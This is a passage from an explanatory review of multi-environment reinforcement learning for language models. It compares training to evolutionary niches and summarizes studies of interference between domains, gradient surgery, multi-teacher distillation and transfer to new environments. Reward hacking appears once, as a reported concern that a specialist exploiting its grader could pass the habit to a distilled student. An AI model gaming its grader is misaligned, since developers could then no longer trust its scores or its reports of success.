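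A single flask can also hold several niches. *Experimental Evolution in Plant-Microbe Systems* describes microbes growing on a limited supply of sugar. Fast growers do well at first, and later the advantage passes to types that can live on very little sugar or on the waste products of the others. The microbes therefore create some of the niches themselves. Each fresh batch of sugar restarts the cycle, and all of the types persist.

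### Networks with changing goals

An organism that copes with many niches might have a separate part for each job, or one interconnected mechanism that does everything. Biologists call a system *modular* when it consists of nearly independent parts. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits, which turn several true-or-false inputs into one output. One goal was to detect when exactly one of X and Y was true *and* exactly one of Z and W was true. The other goal replaced the italicized "and" with "or". Both goals contain the same two sub-problems and differ only in how the circuit must combine the answers.

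When Kashtan and Alon switched regularly between such goals, the circuits became modular and could adapt to each switch with a small change. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal generally did not become modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) recounts that evolution could also be much faster with changing goals, and presents a simple model that suggests why.

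The goals must share sub-problems for this to work, and even that may not be enough. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other. Modularity did not increase under any settings of the model, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. Other simulations suggest that modularity also has other causes. Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks to recognise objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina, a problem that splits naturally into two. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, selection for performance alone produced tangled networks that were slow to adapt, but modular networks evolved once selection also favoured having fewer connections. In *On the role of sparseness in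 the evolution of modularity*, random disturbances to a network's starting state, like sparse connections, strengthened the increase in modularity when selection moved from one target to two.

These results give some reason to expect that tasks with overlapping skills will share parts of a model trained on them. One researcher recommended this sort of mixture to Barber and Denain. But the results are weak evidence about language models, because the circuits were tiny and their goals usually alternated, whereas a typical batch mixes many environments. Also, none of the training recipes described so far rewards a model for having fewer connections.

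### How far the comparison holds

| In biology | In training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Niche | Environment and its grader | Developers choose it and can withdraw it |
| Trade-off | Interference within the weights | All tasks use the same weights |
| Plasticity | Behaviour that depends on the prompt | Very close match |
| Frequency of a variant | Probability of a kind of response | One network stands in for the population |
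| Mutation | Random choice of tokens | The update has a direction |
| Survival and reproduction | Reward | Rewards have no common unit |

Plasticity is the best biological match for a policy trained on many environments. An insect that detected its plant and grew the right body for it would survive 90% of the time on plant A and 70% on plant B, and it would replace both specialists under either hard or soft selection. A policy that can tell the environments apart reaches the same two rates. Unlike gene variants, its separate adaptations compete only to the extent that learning one disturbs the weights the others use.

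The comparison with niches also suggests that a policy might lose skills it stops practising. Mutations that are harmful only in a niche the population has left can build up, because selection no longer removes them. Skills learned in a retired environment are similarly unprotected, although in training the damage would come from updates for other tasks.

The population is the weakest part of the comparison. Sixteen attempts at one prompt differ from sixteen individuals because they all come from one network and leave no descendants. The algorithm uses them to calculate a change to the weights and then discards them. NVIDIA's group of more than ten specialist teachers is a little more like a population, but developers made each one and chose its subject.

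Gradient training also spreads rare behaviours at a different speed from natural selection. Under hard selection, the ratio of A-specialists to B-specialists grows by a quarter per generation, whether A-specialists are rare or common. Suppose instead that a policy's only adjustable number is the logarithm of the ratio of thorough to brief answers, and that training follows the gradient of the mean pass rate. Each step then changes this number in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the share of thorough answers. At q = 1%, the change is about one twenty-fifth of what it is at 50%, so a rare but useful habit at first spreads much more slowly than a rare but useful gene. Real optimisers rescale their steps, which may reduce the gap.

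Mutation is random in the sense that it doesn't favour useful changes over harmful ones, and selection acts on them afterwards. In training, the randomness comes from sampling tokens, and the update then moves billions of weights together in a direction computed from the results. Selection cannot favour a variant that no individual carries, and GRPO similarly learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails.

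Another difference is that hard selection counts surviving adults equally whichever plant they came from, whereas rewards from different graders have no common unit, so developers choose how to weight them against each other. In nature, nobody chooses such weights or retires plant A once 70% of the larvae there survive. The policy's habits also don't usually create new environments, whereas waste products create new niches in a flask.

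### Fitness as a target or a measure

The writer Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection acts on traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment. When soot darkened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths, which hid better from birds, and they became common. When the air cleared, it favoured pale moths, and they returned. Similarly, a breeder who keeps pale moths gives the gene for paleness a high fitness, but the breeder's aim is pale moths, not high fitness. Sotala therefore disputes the premise, often cited by people who worry about advanced AI, that evolution optimised humans for passing on their genes. They argue that because humans then invented contraception, an AI trained to maximise one thing may also end up pursuing another.

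Sotala adds that selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A shrub that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and spreads. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the shrubs did. Some bacteria evolve in a cycle. They gain a poison and its antidote, lose the poison once all of them are immune, and then lose the antidote, which makes the poison useful again. A policy trained by an inconsistent judge can similarly cycle among styles. The theorem about Levene's model does not cover these cases, because each type's success depends on how common the others are.

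Sotala concludes from this that humans have mostly kept the desires that selection favoured, such as wanting and caring for children, but also have other desires that compete with them. An AI selected steadily for one property might keep it more reliably than humans have kept those desires, though Sotala warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

One critic replied that a man today could easily have hundreds of children by donating sperm, yet almost nobody tries. A mind produced by selection can therefore ignore an enormous gain in reproductive success when circumstances change. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks for selection to act on. This explains the behaviour well enough, but it also supports much of the critic's point, since traits that selection favoured in old surroundings may work poorly in new ones. Another critic thought it made little difference whether evolution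 had one target or many. Curiosity and fear of death are old, general drives, and they led people to eradicate smallpox, which no ancestor could have attempted. Sotala replied that those ancestors would still have understood the motive.

A commenter who sided with Sotala extended the argument to reinforcement learning, where reward sets the strength of an update. The commenter argued that to predict what a trained model will do, one should look at the behaviour that the updates strengthened. In one experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. After the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, so the reward function would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

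But a list of favoured behaviours isn't enough to predict the outcome either. The A-specialists and B-specialists each have the same survival rate on a given plant under hard selection as under soft selection. Whether the B-specialists persist depends on how the successes from the two plants combine, which the function specifies.

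## Do environments help or hinder each other within one model?

In the insect example, a larva that does well on plant A doesn't affect how well other larvae survive on plant B, but every environment a language model trains on changes the same weights. Researchers have looked for interference between environments in two main ways and reached opposite conclusions, sometimes with models of the same size.

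### Measuring interference

Each environment has its own gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise its reward fastest. When a batch mixes environments, the weights move along the sum of the gradients. If the step size is η and g_e is the gradient of environment e, a small step changes the reward in e by about

$$\eta\Big(\lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e} g_e\cdot g_d\Big)$$

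The first term is the progress from e's own tasks, and the sum is the effect of all the other environments. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models to judge answers, uses the same expansion to explain interference. If the sum is negative and outweighs the first term, an update can make the model worse at e while improving the total.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the maths gradient is (4, 1) and the chat gradient is (−1, 1). The update follows their sum, (3, 2). Its dot product with each gradient shows that maths improves by 14 units and chat gets worse by 1, although training on chat alone would have improved chat by 2.

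Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is −0.51, an angle of about 121°. Both environments can still improve when the cosine is negative. Chat gets worse in this example because the maths gradient is almost three times as long as the chat gradient. If the two gradients were equally long and at the same angle, both environments would improve, but only about half as fast as each would alone.

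The other method is to train one copy of the model on the mixture and another on a single domain, then compare them on that domain. This is closer to what developers care about, but the result depends on how much practice each copy gets in that domain. If both runs last 1,000 steps and the mixture has five domains, the single-domain copy gets about five times as much practice there, which alone might explain its lead.

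### A mixture that kept up with its specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes this comparison for maths, coding, science, instruction following and office tasks that require tools. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 14 million worked examples. From the resulting model, they trained five specialists with GRPO for 400 steps each, and one model on all five domains for 1,000 steps.

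| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
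| IFEval (instruction following) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixture beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine benchmarks, with less practice in each domain. On average, it received 200 steps' worth of prompts per domain, half of what each specialist received. Tool-use tasks made up about 12% of the pooled prompts, so the mixture got less than a third of the tool-use specialist's practice, yet it scored 1.6 points higher. That lead could be chance, because the researchers ran this benchmark only once.

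Training the five specialists and combining them into one model took about 17,200 GPU hours, while training on the mixture took about 10,050, or 58.3% as many. The combined model averaged 61.6 across the nine benchmarks, and the model trained on the mixture averaged 61.2. When the researchers cut each specialist to 200 steps to equalize the total number of steps, the combined model's average fell to 57.0.

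Some of the benefit comes from skills that several domains share. Training on maths alone raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 58.5, more than training on science did. Training on instruction following raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8. Tool use was the exception. The four specialists trained on other domains improved at it by at most a point, which the researchers attribute to the lack of tool calls in attempts in those domains.

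Averages hide large changes on individual problems. The researchers ran both the maths specialist and the mixture 64 times on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. According to their table, the mixture did better on 12 problems, worse on 9 and the same on 9 (their text gives different counts, 16 better and 11 worse). On one problem the mixture's pass rate was 55% and the specialist's was 5%, but on another the mixture's was 58% and the specialist's was 81%.

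In the layer the study examined most closely, training in any one domain changed about 30% of the weights. For any two domains, the overlap between the two sets of changed weights was 45–48%, compared with 18% for sets chosen at random. Within the overlap, the two domains' changes had a small positive cosine. So these domains competed for the same weights, but on the whole they changed them in slightly compatible directions.

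### Mixtures that fell behind

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, got the opposite result with maths and open-ended chat. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mixtures of 10%, 50% and 90% maths, with chat making up the rest, and scored maths by the final answer and chat with a learned reward model. The mixtures consistently did worse than the best specialists. Even the model trained on 90% maths was worse at maths than one trained only on maths. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the maths and chat gradients was often negative, and the two gradients differed in length.

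They also trained the domains one after the other, and the order mattered. Qwen's maths score ended 1.3 points below the maths specialist's when it trained on chat first, while its chat score ended 9.6 points below the chat specialist's when it trained on maths first. They link this to how predictable the model's word choices are. Maths training makes them more predictable and chat training less so, and a model that has become very predictable explores less in its next stage.

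The later stage can also erase what the model learned in the earlier one. Llama's average chat score was 31.0 when chat came last and −0.1 when maths came last (one of the chat benchmarks gives negative scores to poor answers). The earlier example of retiring an environment for good has the same danger, since the last remaining environment determined the policy's habits. Some developers do train in sequence. NVIDIA gave each domain its own reinforcement-learning stage in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

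Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models*, found interference in a model that answers questions about images. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of perception (mostly counting objects), reading text and charts, visual puzzles, and questions about several images. On seven of eight benchmarks, this model did worse than a specialist trained on the relevant skill, although one of the seven gaps was only 0.07 points.

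Their results also contain a pattern that trade-offs between pairs of domains can't easily explain. On one puzzle benchmark, the model scored 46.4 before reinforcement learning and the four specialists scored between 47.1 and 48.4, but the mixture scored 40.1. On a benchmark with several images per question, the mixture scored 67.8, again lower than the starting model and every specialist. The cause could be conflict between the updates, but it could also be something about that particular run, such as settings that suited the specialists better.

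### Damage between one update and the next

These comparisons use gradients from a single point in training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Step, One Lead* that this misses damage that happens between successive updates. Suppose a maths update lowers the probability of a misleading word in a solution from 20% to 15%, and the next update, for chat, raises it to 19%. The model has lost most of what it had just learned, even if the two gradients were nearly perpendicular when measured at the same point.

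Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of maths, coding, instruction following and chat. The resulting model was clearly worse than specialist models at maths, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse at coding. In small trials, the researchers then applied a maths update followed by a chat update, and measured how much the chat update damaged the model's maths. The damage correlated at 0.40 with how far the chat update reversed the maths update (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Measures based on the gradients at a single point correlated weakly with the damage, at −0.19 and −0.22. The two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction in nine of the 16 trials, but the damage was still large in some of those trials.

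This is a reason to be careful with claims based on cosines alone, but the trials were very artificial. Each used a handful of prompts and updated only the network's last block and output layer, about 2.5% of the weights. The proposed signal also isn't strong. When Lin and colleagues used the previous update to predict which words would bounce back, their predictions scored 0.567 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5.

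They built a training method on this idea. At each step one domain takes the lead and gets extra weight, and the method discourages reversing changes that the previous update made to that domain's words. It did best on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ordinary GRPO on the mixture had lowered this model's coding score from 33.1 to 26.0, while raising its maths and chat scores. The new method raised coding to 45.3 and the average over the four domains from 43.0 to 48.2. But on Qwen3-8B-Base its average was 37.4, compared with 37.0 for just adding a mild penalty for straying from the starting model.

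### Removing the conflict

*Gradient surgery* changes the gradients before adding them up. When two of them have a negative cosine, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and the same for g₂ with the roles swapped. In the two-weight example, the maths gradient (4, 1) becomes (2.5, 2.5) and the chat gradient (−1, 1) becomes about (−0.29, 1.18). Their sum is (2.21, 3.68), which improves maths by 12.5 units instead of 14 and improves chat by 1.5 instead of making it worse by 1.

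The result is the same as multiplying the original maths gradient by 1.18 and the chat gradient by 2.5. With two domains, surgery therefore changes their shares at every step, giving more to the one with the smaller gradient. The formula for average reward is a fixed objective with fixed shares, so it doesn't describe this practice either.

Cai and colleagues apply surgery separately to each module, such as the attention weights of a single layer, because the conflict is severe in some modules and absent in others. Each module therefore has its own effective shares. This raised Qwen's chat average from 38.0 with plain mixing to 50.6, and its maths average from 58.9 to 60.0. Judging by the gaps reported for sequential training, the specialists scored about 47.9 in chat and 61.7 in maths, so the mixture with surgery beat the chat specialist and came within about 1.7 points of the maths specialist.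 Leaving the layer normalisation modules, which rescale the signals passing through the network, out of the surgery caused a dramatic drop in both scores, even though these modules hold very few of the weights.

Other researchers have not always reproduced the benefit. Lin and colleagues found that modular surgery raised the four-domain average from 43.0 to 45.6 on Qwen3-30B-A3B but lowered it from 35.1 to 32.7 on Qwen3-8B-Base, mostly because the coding score fell from 21.2 to 8.8.

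### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Domains | Mixture compared with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B | Maths, coding, science, instructions, tool use | Ahead on 6 of 9 benchmarks |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths, chat | Behind in both |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Maths, coding, instructions, chat | Behind in all four, least in coding |
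| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Four visual skills | Behind on 7 of 8 benchmarks |

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since two studies of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models reached opposite results. There is also no sign that interference disappears as models grow, because the largest model in these comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got worse at coding when it trained on a mixture.

The choice of domains probably matters. *To Mix or To Merge* used only rule-based programs as graders, and three of its five domains involve step-by-step reasoning. The two studies that included chat scored it with a learned reward model, and both found a clear gap there. This fits the idea that training on chat and maths pushes a model's writing style in different directions. But Xiong and colleagues' mixture did badly even though they had no chat domain and scored every answer against a reference.

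The studies also differ in how much the model could already do before reinforcement learning. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it had first trained on 14 million worked examples that included maths, coding, chat and conversations with tools. Cai and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning from the base model. A model that has seen such examples already responds differently to a maths question and a tool request, so it is closer to the policy that can tell its environments apart than to the one that must use the same mix of answers everywhere. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that the earlier training may have increased transfer between domains. No study here varied that training while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is a guess.

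Unequal amounts of training could produce a gap even if the domains did not conflict. Cai and colleagues guarded against this by giving every domain two passes through its data in each experiment. But their runs lasted only around 480 steps, compared with 1,000 for the successful mixture. They also tested sequential training and surgery at twice the length, but not plain mixing, so it is unclear whether plain mixing would have caught up.

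Nobody in this group tested batch size either, though it determines how many prompts from each domain go into an update. The successful mixture had 128 prompts per batch, or about 26 per domain.

### Why NVIDIA trained specialists anyway

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA says it used specialists because, as the number of environments grows, each domain supplies only a few of the samples in a batch, which dilutes its learning signal and makes the domains harder to balance. Ultra's batches had 8,192 rollouts, or 512 prompts with 16 attempts each. With equal shares, each of its fifteen domains would have had about 34 prompts per batch.

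Dilution is different from conflict. A gradient estimated from 34 prompts is roughly four times as noisy as one estimated from 512, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But the noise averages out over many steps, so dilution makes training slower and more expensive without making one skill interfere with another.

Scores improved on ten of the eleven benchmarks NVIDIA reports between the end of supervised training and the end of mixed reinforcement learning. The score on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 34.5 to 44.5, and the score on a test of customer service for a telecoms company rose from 55.7 to 82.7. The only drop was 0.6 points on a set of olympiad maths problems. So if the fifteen domains interfered with each other, this slowed progress more than it undid earlier gains.

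NVIDIA then used its specialists as teachers in *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. A student model answers a prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain scores every token the student wrote. The objective is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \lambda_i\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^{T_i}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

where λ_i is the weight of domain i, y_t is the student's token at position t, and s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. π^{T_i} is the probability that the teacher gives that token, and π_θ is the student's. If the student chose a command with probability 30% and the teacher would have chosen it with probability 60%, the token scores log 2, or about +0.69. If the student's probability was 50% and the teacher's was 5%, it scores about −2.3. The average total is highest, at zero, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

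Distilling the teachers into one student solves two problems with reinforcement learning. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for an attempt that may have taken hundreds of steps. All the teachers' feedback is also in the same unit, a difference in log-probability, so nobody has to decide how many points from a chat judge equal a passed test.

NVIDIA did this in two rounds. After the first, it trained some new teachers starting from the improved student, kept some of the old ones, and distilled again. For areas without a specialist, the student that had finished mixed training served as its own teacher. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a paper on combining teachers, this protects existing knowledge that the student can lose when learning from new teachers.

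### How much of the teachers' skill survived

| Benchmark | Student after mixed training | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPval (office assignments) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
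| IFBench (instruction following) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive coding) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student closed 86% of the gap with its teacher on GDPval and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and it finished four points ahead of the teacher on Terminal Bench. NVIDIA found that the student's advantage was especially large on data-science tasks and suggests that this advantage came from the office-work teacher. If so, the two domains helped each other inside the merged model, producing a result that neither teacher could have achieved alone.

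The student learned less from the general reasoning teacher, closing only 17% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam and 51% on IMOAnswerBench. On LiveCodeBench it closed 32% of the gap with the competitive-coding teacher, which NVIDIA had built from the general reasoning one. NVIDIA attributes this to the general reasoning teacher's training on 40 billion tokens of additional text, mostly worked solutions from another strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On-policy distillation can only score what the student writes, so a student that rarely writes a certain kind of solution gets little useful feedback about it.

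NVIDIA could sometimes get round this with a warm-up, a short stage of supervised training on examples from the teacher's own training data.

| Benchmark | Student | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

For office work and web research, most of the gain depended on the warm-up. These teachers had learned particular ways of working, such as discarding old search results, and a few examples were enough for the student to adopt them. For Humanity's Last Exam the warm-up made almost no difference. NVIDIA believes the student lacked abilities the teacher had gained from the extra data, and could not acquire them by imitating the teacher's style.

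The extra data also makes the gap between student and teacher a poor measure of interference. The teachers had different examples, longer attempts and sometimes different training methods, so they would probably have beaten the mixed model even if the environments had not interfered with each other.

### Other ways to combine specialists

Developers can also combine specialists by doing arithmetic on their weights, most simply by averaging them, if the specialists started from the same model. In *To Mix or To Merge*, averaging the five specialists produced a mean score of 53.7, compared with 48.0 for their common starting point and 61.2 for the mixture. A plain average of five models keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change, which helps explain the weak result. Adding up the specialists' changes instead, with rules for dropping small or contradictory ones, raised the score to 60–61.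 Distillation scored 61.6.

Averaging can also lose one of the skills. When Cai and colleagues averaged their maths and chat specialists, the merged model kept a maths score of 59.6 but scored 6.9 on chat. Xiong and colleagues also found that merging, with a mean score of 70.9, did worse than distillation, with 72.4, although both beat the mixture's 69.3.

The effect of merging two specialists can depend on which one is added to the other. Adding the coding specialist to the maths specialist raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3, but adding the maths specialist to the coding specialist in the same way lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0 to 60.4.

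Distillation can also cause interference, because feedback from all the teachers updates the same weights. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested students of three sizes, with teachers that specialised in skills such as maths, coding and following instructions. The student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the maths teacher's advantage. Feedback about following instructions varied several times as much as feedback about maths, so it dominated the updates. Scaling each domain's feedback by its spread helped, mainly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces similar imbalances to differences in response length, unequal gaps between teachers and student, and outdated rewards. Using a common unit for feedback is evidently not enough to give the domains equal influence.

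Xiong and colleagues worried that a specialist that had learned to exploit its grader would teach the student to do the same. They had each specialist write down what distinguished its successes from its failures, and showed those notes to the specialist, but not to the student, during distillation. This raised the mean score from 72.4 to 73.1, but that small gain doesn't directly show whether any reward hacking was removed.

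### Who uses specialists

Leading developers have used both approaches. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were trained on mixtures, while GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and MiMo-V2-Flash, from Xiaomi, were built by training separate specialists and then combining them. Several later models in 2026 were also built by combining specialists, at very different scales.

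- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, distilled into one model. All twelve would not fit on the accelerators at once, so the developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded whichever teacher a prompt needed.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes just two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.
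- *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four teachers for a model with only 0.3 billion parameters. Its developers wanted to avoid competing updates in a mixture, and also a final policy that depended on the order of training.
- *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the weights of five image-and-text specialists first and uses the result as the student, which the same five specialists then teach.

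The last recipe addresses the same problem as NVIDIA's warm-up. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) explains that a teacher's feedback becomes less useful as the student's text grows less like the teacher's, and merging brings the two closer before distillation begins.

The popularity of specialists is weak evidence that skills compete inside a network, because specialists also have practical advantages. Beam's developers like that they can train and test each expert separately. NVIDIA developed its teachers and student in parallel. Long agent tasks also delay a mixed training run, and a specialist can use the batch size and time limit that suit its domain.

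### Competition for weights or for training

Ultra's results suggest that, for most practical skills, environments don't compete for limited room in the weights. If they did, merging the specialists would lose much of what they had learned, but on six of the eleven benchmarks the merged student finished within three points of its teacher or ahead of it. The network had trailed its office-work teacher by about 20 points after mixed training, yet after the merge it kept nearly all of that teacher's skill along with the others. NVIDIA has other explanations for the remaining shortfalls, such as missing data.

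Environments seem to compete mainly over updates, through how many samples each domain gets, how noisy its gradient is, and whether the next step undoes the last one. A model with a fixed budget may learn office work faster from a run devoted to it, much as some microbes specialise only because specialists evolve faster.

The Ultra results cannot settle this, because NVIDIA did not report a version that used the teachers' computing and data for a longer mixed run. The closest comparison is the five-domain experiment with Qwen3-4B, where mixed training came within half a point of the merged specialists at 58.3% of the cost. But that model was much smaller, and the experiment covered five domains instead of fifteen, with none of the hour-long tasks that make mixed training awkward.

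In the same experiment, the mixture got worse at a skill that no grader rewarded. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning, without the final answer, and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 83.3% of the time on average, and the specialists stayed between 77.0% and 91.1%. The distilled model scored 81.0%, but the mixture fell to 58.1% overall and 27.5% on instruction-following tasks. The researchers interpret this as a kind of interference between domains. They used a single prompt for the test and counted unreadable verdicts as rejections, so some of the drop could come from a change in formatting. The distilled model and the mixture performed almost the same on the nine benchmarks, so a developer who compared them only on those would have missed the difference.

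## Does training on many environments carry over to new ones?

Tests that resemble the training tasks can miss changes like the one in the model trained on the five-domain mixture, which became worse at judging its own reasoning. They also can't show how a model will perform in settings that no developer built.

For an agent trained to buy things in a simulated online shop, a request for a different pair of shoes is a new task in a trained environment. A travel site with other pages and commands is a new environment of a familiar kind. A game about tidying a house, with nothing to buy or search for, is a new kind of environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building worlds with different rules, and argues that language agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. The boundaries are fuzzy,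 since a shop and a travel site both have a search box, but success at buying different shoes is weak evidence that the agent can tidy a house.

### From one environment to another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text-based environments: an online shop (WebShop), quiz questions with a search engine (SearchQA), a Minecraft crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

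The models had little trouble with new tasks in an environment they had trained in. The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones. After the larger model trained on only the easy shop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

They then trained a separate copy of the model in each environment and tested it in all five. These are the larger model's scores:

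| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training in one environment raised the score there by 41 points and in the others by 3.4 points. Scores in the other environments rose in 15 of 20 cases and fell in five.

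The largest gain in an environment the agent had not trained on was 18.5 points, in the shop after training on SearchQA. The untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. The shop is arguably a familiar kind of environment for an agent that has learned to use a search engine.

The largest drop in score was in the shop after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of available actions that BabyAI, alone among the five environments, gives at every step. They say the agent came to depend on the list, which would make this a local adaptation that does harm elsewhere. But the design of the environment can't be the whole explanation, because the same training, with the same lists, raised the smaller model's shop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

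The researchers also trained the larger model in several environments one after another. When it trained in all five, the order made little difference to its final scores in those environments, unlike in the maths and chat experiments of Cai and colleagues. But order made a large difference in new environments. A model that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10 points higher in ALFWorld, than one that trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one works like an easy-to-hard curriculum.

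### Four hundred puzzles

*RLVE* (2025) tested whether adding environments improves carry-over. It used 400 hand-built environments, each of which generates problems at adjustable difficulty and checks the answers with a program. The Sudoku environment starts from a completed grid and blanks out some of the cells, so nobody has to solve the puzzle in advance. The calculus environment picks a function, computes its derivative, and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The model has to reason to an answer without running code.

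Training in each environment starts with its easiest problems. When the model answers at least 90% of the hardest current problems correctly, the environment adds a harder level, keeping at most four levels in use. This prevents groups of attempts that all get the same score. With a fixed range of easy sorting problems, the model eventually mastered them all and stopped learning.

The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and tested them on 50 problems from each of the 50 held-out environments. All four models were more accurate with each larger set. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement must come from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems.

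The result suggests that training taught some shared skill rather than only a collection of niche ones, since 256 separate tricks would not help with a 257th puzzle. But the held-out puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles, and some had close relatives in it. The collection includes AndOr_Sequence_Counting, AntiPalindromicSubstringCounting and AlmostCompleteGraphCycleCounting. A larger training set is more likely to contain a close relative of any given test puzzle, so part of the improvement could come from adaptation to similar puzzles. Checking whether accuracy also rose on the puzzles least like anything in training would help to separate these explanations.

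The researchers also trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model, on all 400 environments and tested it on six ordinary benchmarks of maths, coding and logic. Its developers had already trained it on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Training on the puzzles raised its average score by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

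The puzzles were not meant to resemble real tasks, so this carry-over is broader than carry-over from one puzzle to another. It does not show that the model could handle a new kind of environment, though, because its earlier training already included maths, coding and logic. The comparison also changes both the tasks and the way their difficulty adjusts. Models trained on 256 environments did worse with a fixed range of difficulty than with adjustable difficulty, so some of the 3.37 points probably came from the adjustment.

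A second comparison started from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning. With the same set-up, training on the puzzles gave scores about two points higher, on average across the six benchmarks, than training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult maths problems. The puzzle-trained model did better on coding and logic, where one would expect maths training to help less, and also on two of the maths benchmarks. The two models scored about the same on the AIME exams.

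### Environments written by a model

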